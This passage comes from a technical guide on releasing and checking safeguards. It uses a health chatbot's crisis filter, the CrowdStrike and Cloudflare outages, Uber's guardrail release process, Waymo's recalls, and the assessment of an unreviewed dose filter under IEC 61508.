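But it also means nobody acts on the correct alarms. In a week of shadow mode, the crisis filter would detect nearly 700 people in crisis and show none of them a helpline. They would be no worse off than the week before, but the company would have a list of them. It could learn most of what it needs by running the filter on old conversations, and limit the live shadow run to a day or two to check for delays and crashes. There is little official help with such choices. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials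 of medical AI are not yet standardised, and cites another 2026 review that found no formal guidance on them.

### How large the first group should be

Suppose the crisis banner freezes the app in 1 conversation in 2,000, always on one old model of phone. By the same arithmetic as for misses in a test, the chance of seeing at least one freeze in a first group of 1,000 conversations is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. For a 95% chance, the group must include about 6,000 conversations, or three times 2,000. At the health company, a group with 1% of the traffic would take 12 days to reach that number, and a group with 5% would take two and a half.

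The first freeze occurs after 2,000 conversations on average, whether the group is large or small. But a larger group will have more freezes before the release is stopped. If the decision to stop comes a day after the first freeze, a release to 5% of traffic causes about one more freeze, while a release to everyone causes 25.

The figure of 6,000 also depends on somebody noticing the first freeze. If users report only a third of freezes and no software detects them, the company needs about 18,000 conversations. If the app sometimes freezes without the banner too, a single report doesn't show that the banner caused the freeze, and the company has to compare freeze rates between a group with the banner and a group without it.

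Conversations are often not independent either. The problem may occur every time for a person with the old phone and will never occur for a person with a newer one, so the company should count users as well as conversations. *RAW* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how people respond when a chatbot refuses a request, warns that repeat users are usual in logs from live products.

Even 6,000 conversations is a small number for detecting serious harms, because only about 12 of them would involve a crisis. A fault that affected one crisis in ten would occur in 1 conversation in 5,000, so the company would need 15,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. On average, three people in crisis would encounter the fault during those conversations, so the team should look for such faults offline.

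The first group also has to resemble the users who come later. Staff are convenient because they report problems, but few of them will be using the health chatbot in a crisis on an old phone. Microsoft sensibly suggests that companies updating its security software start with their less valuable machines, but choosing patients this way would be hard to defend. A random sample of users is usually fairer and more informative. Each user should stay in the same group so the banner doesn't come and go between conversations.

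The company can keep running the filter in shadow mode for everyone else and compare people who saw the banner with similar people who would have seen it on the same days. Using the same days matters because conditions can change quickly. In the logs used for *RAW*, the overall refusal rate tripled during data collection. The outcome *RAW* treats as most defensible is whether the user is still engaging at the third turn of the conversation. That wouldn't show whether someone had called the helpline, but it could show that banners were driving people away.

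Engineers at a plant with a single furnace can still introduce a new shutdown rule in stages, even though they can't start with 1% of users. They can first let the rule sound an alarm without shutting down the furnace, then let it act while extra staff are present, and only then leave it running overnight. The existing shutdown system has to stay active throughout.

### Rules for stopping

As with test thresholds, the team should write down in advance what would make it stop the release. If the crisis filter goes first to 5% of users, the rules might be these.

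| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The filter acts in more than 7% of conversations on any day | Pause: keep the group at its current size and find out why |
| People shown an unneeded banner leave the conversation 10 percentage points more often than the comparison group | Pause |
| The app freezes when the banner appears | Withdraw the banner from that type of phone |
| Because of the filter, a person in crisis gets neither a reply nor a helpline | Withdraw the filter from the whole group at once |

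The first limit allows for random variation. With 2,500 conversations a day, a filter that normally acts in about 5% of them would almost never reach 7% by chance. Software can enforce a rule like that automatically at any hour.

One bad sign should be enough to stop the release, even if everything else looks excellent. The staged plan in *High Time for Pathology AI* scores each tool's readiness, but a high score in one area can't make up for failing a critical requirement in another. The plan also calls for named clinical and technical owners to approve the launch. Nobody has formally validated the plan, according to the review.

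### Rehearsing the withdrawal

An off switch can itself fail. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, described a case from 5 December 2025. The company was hurrying to protect its customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building web pages, and released the main change gradually. When an internal testing tool turned out not to support the change, engineers switched the tool off through a different system, which reached every server within seconds.

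Cloudflare's engineers followed the standard procedure and used a kill switch that had worked in earlier incidents. But nobody had ever used it on the type of rule they were disabling, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

Switching off a safeguard also changes the system, so a team should test doing so on the first group before the need arises. With the crisis filter, someone should turn it off and on again, time each step, and check what happens to conversations already in progress. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if monitoring detects a problem, according to its *Code Orange*. In April 2026, more than 200 Cloudflare staff took part in a drill of the company's emergency procedures.

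### Withdrawing a safeguard restores the danger

Withdrawing a safeguard brings back the original danger, as removing an emergency patch does. By contrast, when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, users went back to a better model.

Suppose the crisis filter is live for everyone when the company discovers the problem with old phones. The filter shows about 2,600 banners a day, and 25 of them freeze the app. About one of those 25 people is in crisis. Withdrawing the filter would spare that person a frozen app but leave 98 people a day without a helpline. On the affected phones, the company should instead turn off the banner and put the helpline number in the text of the chatbot's replies.

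Withdrawal is easier if the team has decided beforehand what will replace the safeguard. Cloudflare now goes back to the last working configuration. If there isn't one, it has decided case by case whether to let traffic through or block it. A new safeguard has no earlier version to go back to, so the crisis filter's requirement is to show the banner with every reply if the filter breaks. That fallback fails if the banner is the problem, so the team needs a second fallback that doesn't use the banner.

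### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The outage that CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused on 19 July 2024 shows what can happen when a protective update reaches everyone at once. CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches customers' computers for signs of an attack. The faulty update was a set of pattern-matching rules, separate from the company's AI models. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine.

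CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new program code for Falcon went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to customers generally, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates to detection rules didn't go through these stages, because CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data. An executive told Congress that the company sent out such updates 10 to 12 times a day (CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*).

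CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of Falcon added a template for one type of rule. The template defined 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. The tests didn't expose the mismatch because they used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The template passed a stress test on 5 March, and CrowdStrike released four rules based on it by 24 April without trouble.

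On 19 July the company released two more rules, one of which needed a specific value in the 21st field. A validator, a program that checks rules before release, approved that rule because the validator also expected 21 inputs. When Falcon looked up the 21st value, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike reversed the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, or less than 1% of those running Windows, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The reversal protected machines that hadn't yet received the update but didn't repair those that had crashed. Fixing those meant starting each one in safe mode and deleting the faulty file (GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*). Getting about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows back online took until 29 July.

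The company had released the rules because it trusted the March stress test, the validator and the four earlier successes. But the stress test and the earlier rules had never used the 21st field, and the validator wrongly assumed that the program supplied it. A staged release would not have depended on any of these. The fault crashed machines so readily that a first group of 100 would almost certainly have revealed it within minutes.

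Speed was a weak argument against staging this update, because its purpose was to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The argument is more reasonable for updates that protect customers directly, since those who get a rule later stay exposed for longer. But even a rule that blocks an attack in progress can usually wait ten minutes while it runs on a few hundred machines.

CrowdStrike changed several layers at once:

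- **The program** now checks the number of inputs, both when engineers build it and when it runs.
- **The tests** put a specific value in every field, and every new rule gets its own test. Previously, the company had stress-tested each template with one sample rule.
- **The validator** was to reject rules that use more fields than the program supplies.
- **The release** starts with a small group and moves through larger ones, with a wait at each step to collect data. Customers can choose when and where they receive new rules.

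By the following summer, Falcon could also detect that a machine was crashing repeatedly and switch it to safe mode without human help, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). Reversing the update had not fixed machines that were already stuck crashing. These accounts of the repairs come from CrowdStrike itself, although it also hired two outside firms to review the code. Microsoft now requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them, according to its *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025).

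Prompts and filter thresholds are also configuration data. A company that releases code in stages but changes its prompts for all users at once has the same gap that CrowdStrike had.

### A current design for AI guardrails

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber releases changes to the filters around its AI agents. Each agent has plain-English lists of what users may ask, what the agent may answer, and what to block. A language model reads the lists and allows or blocks each message. To change the filter, staff edit a copy of the current lists, leaving the live version unchanged.

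The edited copy then has to meet preset limits on three pools of test cases:

- The **golden** pool contains clear-cut cases that the filter must continue to get right, so it works as a regression test.
- The **adversarial** pool contains attempts to manipulate the agent, and difficult borderline cases.
- The **production** pool contains samples of live traffic.

Staff keep the cases that prompted the change out of the test. A stronger model classifies unlabelled production cases without access to the filter's decisions, and reviewers then check the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

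If the copy passes, an independent person reviews it. The copy then runs in shadow mode on a sample of traffic, takes effect for a limited share, and replaces the old version. The lists are frozen throughout, so the version that goes live is the one that passed the tests. If something goes wrong, Uber stops the release and keeps or restores the previous lists. This is quick because it doesn't involve reinstalling software, but the previous lists may not cover the new attack that prompted the change.

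The evidence that the filter works is fairly good. On the team's own benchmark, the share of bad messages that got through fell from 25.0% with only a general description of the agent to 4.7% with a refined list of permitted requests. Pal and colleagues report that in live use the filter wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate messages and allows under 2% of those it should block, though they don't say how many cases these rates are based on.

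When the team added a list of forbidden requests to the list of permitted ones, the share of bad messages that got through fell further, to 2.0%. But the share of legitimate messages blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

There is much less evidence that the release process works. Pal and colleagues don't report how many faulty updates each stage caught, how many reached users anyway, or whether staff have ever had to restore an old version and how long it took. The low error rates in live use could come from a good release process or from a good filter that has rarely needed one.

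## Checking in service that a fix worked

After a fix reaches every user, somebody still has to check that the original problem has stopped. This is hard when the problem was rare, because a rare problem doesn't occur on most days even if nobody has fixed it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has spent more than a year on a fault involving school buses, and whether the fix worked is still disputed.

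### From the August release to the December recall

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus) out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses, then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. An older feature made a car move if the software classified it as blocking a "priority vehicle", such as a public bus or school bus. The feature had not caused this behaviour until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. That change was in the release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software then sometimes classified cars waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove off. A hazard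 analysis that looked for conflicts between rules might have found this one on paper.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on, which Waymo's field monitoring detected. A media report described another Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Atlanta on the same date, then drove around it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on that report alone. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

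In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate of these events and found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix, an urgent software change outside the normal schedule. Waymo validated the hotfix internally and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and on 10 December the company filed one for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

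This was fairly careful for emergency work. A committee made the decision, the software was tested first, and the release was gradual. But it took 38 days to get from the first known event to the decision and another 18 for the fix to reach the last car. Waymo's filing mentions no restriction on driving near school buses in the meantime and gives no test results. The same release contained other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which may have helped but make it harder to tell what effect each change had.

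### What happened after the fix

Austin's school district had been keeping its own count of the times Waymo cars illegally passed its buses. In November it told Waymo of 19 since the start of the school year, including one when a student was still crossing the road. It asked the company to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). On 24 November, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would stop driving during those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

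Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the Austin incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had made software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because the last cars didn't get the update until 17 November and Waymo attributes citations as late as 14 November to the old behaviour. A 20th citation is harder to explain this way. The district told CBS News, in *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, that it came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

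Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December that the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". This may well have been true, but it doesn't show whether the fix worked, because a car could pass stopped buses less often than people do and still have the defect. Human drivers are also a poor standard here, as a case the following month showed.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes an incident in Austin. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. After three cars went past the bus, the Waymo sent the company's remote assistance staff the question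 "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, five human drivers and the Waymo passed the bus during that stop.

The incident happened during hours when the district had asked Waymo not to drive, so the company had not taken all its cars off Austin's roads in those hours. Another incident followed on 14 January, with a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB was still investigating the cause when it published its account in March.

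On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. This question is separate from how the cars respond to buses.

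On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the December remedy was adequate and to find the causes of what it calls "post-remedy reports". Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes that phrase from the opening document. NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed, but it said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

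Both statements can be true. The later incidents may have happened mostly between November and March, in which case the hotfix wasn't enough and something later helped.

Far more time passed after the fix than before it, so "most incidents came after the fix" also sounds worse than it is. Austin's school year had run for about 13 weeks when the hotfix was complete, and about 35 more school weeks passed before the query. If there were 20 incidents before the fix and 25 after it, most would have come after it, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half, from 1.5 to 0.7. That would be an improvement, though still a poor result for a remedy meant to end the behaviour.

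### Telling the explanations apart

Incidents after a fix could have at least five causes, and several may apply at once. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for records that would largely distinguish these causes (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*).

| Explanation | What the records would show | Data NHTSA requested |
|---|---|---|
| Some cars still had the old software | The incidents end once the last car has the update | The exact software version in each car at the time |
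| The fix failed | Updated cars still conclude that they are blocking the bus, and pull away | An explanation of the software's decision in each case, with the car's planned path and its predictions for others |
| A different fault has the same effect | Updated cars pass the bus for another reason, such as not recognising its signals | The same, plus how the cars detect and classify stopped school buses |
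| The human backup erred | The car stops and asks for help, and a person gives the wrong answer | The time of each request for help, and video of the response |
| Reporting rose | There are more reports but no more illegal passes per bus encountered | How many stopped school buses each car has met, and how Waymo learned of each incident |

Human error explains part of at least one incident. On 12 January the car stopped and waited until the agent answered, so that case is poor evidence that the old fault had survived. The system's design also contributed, because one mistaken "No" was enough to send the car past a bus with its stop arms out. A stricter design could require a second agent to agree, or keep the car still whenever its cameras appear to show a stop arm. Retraining the agent would not show whether either change works.

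There may also have been a second fault. In its filing, Waymo attributes 12 citations to the behaviour it fixed, but by 5 December the districts in Austin and Atlanta had counted a total of 26 incidents. Some of the other 14 may have involved the same behaviour without leading to a citation. If any had a different cause, the hotfix would not have prevented a repeat.

More reporting probably accounts for some of the count. The bus in the January case had cameras to record drivers who pass its stop arm, and a district already writing to regulators about Waymo has good reason to check the footage. But more reporting can't explain the whole count, at least for autumn 2025, because Waymo's own engineers were investigating a rise in the rate.

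To tell whether a later incident came from a failed fix or a different fault, engineers can replay its recorded sensor data in a simulator with the priority-vehicle feature switched off. If the car now stays put, that feature is still the cause, but if it pulls away anyway, something else is wrong. Engineers should also replay the incidents from before the fix on the new software. If the cars still pull away, the hotfix has not solved the original problem.

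The cause determines the repair, but it matters much less when deciding whether to restrict the cars in the meantime, because a child crossing in front of a bus is in the same danger under any of the first four explanations.

### How long a quiet period must last

Teams often conclude that a fix worked because nothing has gone wrong for a while. How long that while must be depends on how often things went wrong before. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ a week, the chance of seeing none in t weeks is

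P = e^(−λt).

Austin counted 19 incidents in about 13 school weeks, so the weekly rate λ was about 1.46. If nothing had changed, one clear week would still occur 23% of the time, and two in a row about 5% of the time, which is the usual significance level. The shortcut for zero misses in a test also works here. Dividing 3 by the old rate of 1.46 gives 2.05 clear weeks needed to reach that level.

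Two clear weeks only support the claim that the rate has fallen at all. If q is the share of the old rate that might remain, the required quiet period is

t = 3 / (qλ).

| Claim about the fix | Clear school weeks needed |
|---|---|
| The rate has fallen | 2 |
| The fix removed at least half of the incidents | 4 |
| The fix removed at least 90% | 21 |
| The fix removed at least 99% | 205 |

An American school year has about 36 weeks of classes, so the last row would take nearly six years. No company will wait that long, and to support strong claims it needs evidence it can gather faster than a long record without incidents.

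School holidays don't count towards any of these periods. A car can't pass a stopped school bus when no school buses are running, so a week in July will have no incidents whether or not the fix works. There were eight weeks between 17 November 2025 and 12 January 2026, but only about five had school because of Thanksgiving and the Christmas break. Weeks in which Waymo kept its cars away from schools would not count either, for the same reason.

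The number of stopped buses the cars have met is the better measure, because it also accounts for changes in fleet size. If the cars meet twice as many buses a week as before, each week provides as much evidence as two did before. The formula still works if λ is the number of incidents per thousand buses and t is the number of buses in thousands.

The old rate is also uncertain. Nineteen incidents in 13 weeks is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 11 to 30 over that period. At the low end, a team would need three and a half weeks without an incident instead of two. Most cars also didn't get the faulty software until about a month into the school year, so the 13-week average may understate how often the fault occurred once the software was installed.

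A single incident doesn't always mean that a fix has failed, but it does mean waiting longer to show that the fix worked. With one incident during the period, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so it takes a little over three weeks to show that the rate has fallen at all. When the Austin district reported its 20th citation in early December, Austin had probably had only about nine school days since the update was complete. Even with the fault unchanged, there would be about a one-in-four chance of one incident or none in nine school days, so the district's figures could not yet support a claim of success. Waymo may have had better grounds for its claim in its own logs, which would include all the buses its cars had stopped for properly.

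The company's later statement is much stronger. The period from the end of March to early November 2026 included about 20 school weeks. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the old fault came in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. By the formula, 20 weeks without a citation, compared with that rate, support a fall of about 90%. The period starts just after the last citation, so it was bound to begin with some time without one, but that would not explain 20 such weeks if the old rate had continued.

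Citations don't capture every illegal pass. The first event that Waymo traced to this fault didn't lead to a citation, and neither will any that no camera or police officer sees. A count of illegal passes per thousand buses, taken from the cars' own recordings, would be better evidence of whether the fix worked.

### Restrictions on flooded roads and freeways

In 2026 Waymo first responded to two other faults by restricting where its cars could drive. These interim restrictions need checking in service just as software fixes do.

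On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. That same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA did not accept the restriction as the final remedy. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it marked that part of the report "Remedy Not Supplied" and asked for an amended version. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

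The freeway problem took longer to address and went through more rounds of fixes. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had put other measures in place, including better awareness of closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

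The April measures dealt with cars that failed to notice a closed ramp. In May the cars crossed into a closed lane from the lane next to it, either because they failed to recognise the construction zone or because they gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. The second cause resembles the school bus fault, in which a sensible rule also took priority when it should not have.

On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It installed new software between 16 and 29 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, presumably starting with those that already had the update. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car if it might be in one.

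The fix didn't end the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes marked as closed with cones. Nobody was hurt in any of the 11 incidents.

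California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, noting that the latest incidents had come despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The partial restrictions work only if someone knows where the floods or closed lanes will be. A flood can appear where the forecast showed no special risk, and a crew can put out cones that aren't on any list of planned closures. A ban on all freeway driving avoids this problem because the locations of freeways are already known. But it also takes away far more service, so a company will naturally try the narrower measure first. That's reasonable if the company tests the measure separately before the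 cars rely on it. Waymo could, for example, have counted how many of the previous month's closures its new controls would have kept the cars away from.

The quiet-period formula needs care here because the 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days. Seven cars that meet the same cones on the same night are closer to one event than to seven. If each day counts as one event, there were three events in a little over five weeks, and it would take more than five clear weeks to show improvement. Treating all 13 entries as independent would shorten that wait to just over one week. The longer estimate is still very rough because it is based on only three events.

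Incidents may still follow a long quiet period. Those in the November recall start on 1 October, more than three months after the cars began returning to freeways. If the summer really was free of such incidents, that period would have passed the test on either count. A clear record applies to the software, roads and traffic of the time, so the company has to start counting again when any of these changes much. For instance, the June recall covered only fifth-generation Waymo systems, while the November one also covers the sixth generation.

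### Waymo's recalls together

Waymo's earliest recalls concerned telephone poles and confusion around towed vehicles, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026). The following recalls came later.

| Recall filed | Fault | Vehicles | First response | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Low-speed collisions with gates and chains | 1,212 | New software from 7 November 2024 | Recall filed six months later |
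| December 2025 | Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Hotfix, 5 to 17 November 2025 | More incidents; NHTSA query in November 2026 |
| May 2026 | Driving into floods on faster roads | 3,791 | Restriction on the day of the incident | Service paused in Georgia and Texas |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Restriction in April | Seven more entries in May; wider restriction, then new software |
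| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Change to reduce exposure, 6 November | Three more entries on 9 November; freeway driving stopped |
| November 2026 | Mishandling manual traffic control at intersections | 4,488 | New software, complete on 6 November | Recall filed 13 days later |

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the last of these followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. On 20 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

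In four of the six cases, further incidents followed the first response, so anyone planning a fix of this kind should expect to need a second one. A long list of recalls doesn't prove that a company is unsafe. Waymo has published figures showing that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and a company that hid its faults would have a shorter list.

The recall process doesn't check whether the fix worked. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) reminded Waymo that a manufacturer must send eight quarterly reports after a recall, then three annual ones. These reports mainly cover how many vehicles have been repaired, which is useful when millions of owners have to visit a garage. But when the manufacturer owns every car and can update them all within two weeks, the first report will show that the recall is complete,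 even if the cars are still passing stopped school buses.

### Planning the check before the release

Before releasing a fix, a team should decide how it will check that the fix worked, because afterwards everyone involved would like to find that it did. The plan should call for counting incidents and the occasions on which one could have happened, and for recording the software version for each. It should also assign the counting to someone who didn't write the fix.

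The incidents should come from at least two sources, one of them outside the company. This guards against bias, and it also gives a rough idea of how many incidents everybody missed. If a company finds a incidents, a school district finds b, and c of them are on both lists, the likely total is

N = ab / c.

Suppose the company finds 15 incidents and the district finds 20, with 12 on both lists. The total is then about 25. The two lists together contain 23 different incidents, so about two are on neither. The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice the most blatant cases tend to be on both, so the true total is probably higher.

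The plan should also state what would reopen the case, and a response should be ready if that happens. For the school bus hotfix, the rule could be that the fix is incomplete if even one updated car pulls away because its software classifies it as blocking the bus, no matter how many weeks have passed without an incident. In Austin, the response could have been to keep driverless cars off the roads during the hours the district had asked for, starting the same day.

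Cars that stay away from school buses provide no evidence about how they behave near them. Waymo can still gather this kind of evidence on freeways, where it told CBS News it would continue testing with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over before a car enters a closed lane. The company can record each takeover as an entry that would have happened. The same method could work with buses. A company can also hire a bus, park it on a closed track with its lights flashing, and send cars past from every direction. It would be wise to include a side street, since the car in Atlanta approached from one. A week of these tests could produce more encounters with a stopped bus than many cars have in a school term.

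Staged tests are even easier to run on a chatbot. Suppose the health company has fixed a fault that kept its crisis banner from appearing when users pasted in lab results. It can send 30 new messages of that kind to the live product every day from accounts marked as tests. If the banner appears every time for five days, the company will have the 150 trials it needs to support its 2% limit for such messages, much sooner than if it waited for real users to complain.

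Some safeguards in industrial plants may not have to act for years, so engineers test them at fixed intervals, which they call proof testing. For instance, they send a gas detector a puff of test gas and check that it closes the valve. An AI filter for a rare danger needs the same kind of testing, and the intervals can be much shorter because sending a test message costs almost nothing.

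## Assessing a safeguard already in use without review

A team can plan tests only for the safeguards it knows about. Suppose an engineer at the health company is tracing a complaint and finds that a short program between the chatbot and the app deletes any number followed by "mg". Nobody on the team wrote it. It has been running for about 18 months, with no written requirement, test results or approval.

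The complaint came from a user who had asked about paracetamol. The chatbot's reply included the warning "never take more than 4,000 mg in a day", but the user saw "never take more than in a day".

### Why deleting it at once is risky

Removing a safeguard is also a modification, even when the filter in question is clearly doing some harm and would take only a minute to delete. Other parts of the product may have come to rely on it. For example, the team may have relaxed a line in the system prompt last year because its tests showed that no drug doses were reaching users. Those tests ran with the filter on, so nobody knows what the chatbot would say without it to a person in crisis who asked how much of a drug is lethal.

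A safeguard can also be hard to recognise. A blank margin on an ECG screen might be there to stop other windows from covering the trace, but a developer tidying up the display could easily mistake it for wasted space. Nuclear regulators share this concern. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), a common position of 11 regulators and technical bodies, requires a check that leaving a function of existing software unused won't reduce safety, even if nobody asked for that function.

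Removing a safeguard is sometimes right, as it was for the remaining liners at Fermi 1, but the engineers there had reason to think the plant didn't need them. At the health company, nobody yet knows what the filter is for.

If the filter's mistakes are serious, the company can switch off answers about doses while it investigates. This protects users from both the filter's mistakes and the replies it has been blocking.

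### From discovery to decision

1. List the safeguard. Save an exact copy, and record where it runs, who can change it and roughly when it went live. Then search the same places for others, because someone who added one filter this way may well have added more.
2. Find what depends on it. Look at the prompts, filters and staffing decisions that people have changed since it went live. Switching it off in a copy of the product and running the full regression test will reveal some of the rest.
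3. Stop further edits. Test results apply to one version, and a helpful colleague who fixes the paracetamol problem halfway through will make them worthless. Staff on duty can still switch off the whole function in an emergency.
4. Reconstruct the requirement from the version history, the incident reports of the weeks before the safeguard appeared, and anyone who remembers them.
5. Test the safeguard against that requirement, and run a hazard analysis, as for a new one.
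6. Keep it, rebuild it or remove it. Someone with the authority to do any of these should decide, and write down why.

The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. If no records survive, the team has to work out the requirement from the program itself, as the nuclear regulators require when a specification is missing. But a program always meets a requirement copied from its behaviour. "Delete any number followed by mg" describes the filter accurately but can't be used to judge whether the filter is any good. The team also has to work out what danger the author wanted to prevent, which was probably that the chatbot would tell someone how much of a drug would kill them. By that standard, the filter fails within minutes of testing because it lets through "half a gram" and "20 tablets".

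To decide, the team needs to know what the filter does to real replies. Suppose it acted in 1,400 conversations last week, and the company still has the unfiltered text. A pharmacist reads a random sample of 200. In 30 of them the filter deleted a number that would have been dangerous for that user, in 150 it deleted something harmless, and in 20 the deletion made the reply dangerous. At those rates, the filter stopped about 210 dangerous doses over the week and made about 140 replies dangerous.

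With figures like these, the company should replace the filter with a safeguard that recognises dangerous requests and withholds the whole answer, and it should keep dose questions switched off until the replacement is ready. If the pharmacist had found no dangerous numbers, and tests with the filter off had shown the same, the company could remove the filter, but it should do so in stages, as it would for a release.

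### Routes for software that already exists

Safety standards also have to deal with this problem, because companies often want to reuse programs written years ago under different rules.

The software part of IEC 61508 allows three routes to accepting software, which The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) explains for assessors. The first is for software whose developers followed the standard from the start, so it doesn't help with an unreviewed safeguard. The second relies on a record of use, and the third on a later assessment.

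To claim that its software is "proven in use", a company must know how many copies are running, not counting blocks of licences that nobody can trace. It also needs a complete version history and a database of faults, with an estimate of how many faults users never reported. The faults must be getting rarer. The company uses this data to calculate a probability of failure, which it compares with the limit for the safety integrity level it wants.

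IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a specification intended to replace the standard's wording on this route, is stricter. It allows the claim only for levels 1 and 2, the two least demanding. The hardware and the pattern of demands must be identical to those in the earlier use, and the combinations of inputs that the software will meet must have occurred in that use with the same relative frequency.

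Even without these conditions, supporting the claim requires a long record. A level 2 safeguard must fail on fewer than 1 in 100 of the occasions when it is needed, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 occasions without a failure. If a furnace needs its emergency cut-off four times a year, collecting that record would take 75 years with one furnace, or nine months with a hundred identical ones.

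When the record is too short, the company can have the software assessed as it stands, even though its developers didn't follow the standard. The company has to specify what the software must do in its new use, as precisely as for any other safety software. It also needs a design description, reviews and tests that cover all of the code, and a list of credible failures with a defence against each. If the program has functions that the new system doesn't need, the company must show that they can't interfere.

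This is the realistic route for most unreviewed safeguards, and it resembles the six steps above. A company can also combine routes, for example by relying on the record of use for an old version, assessing the changes made since, and following the standard from then on. The 61508 Association says bluntly that a company with no evidence to support an assessment cannot use the software in a safety system.

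### The legacy clause for medical software

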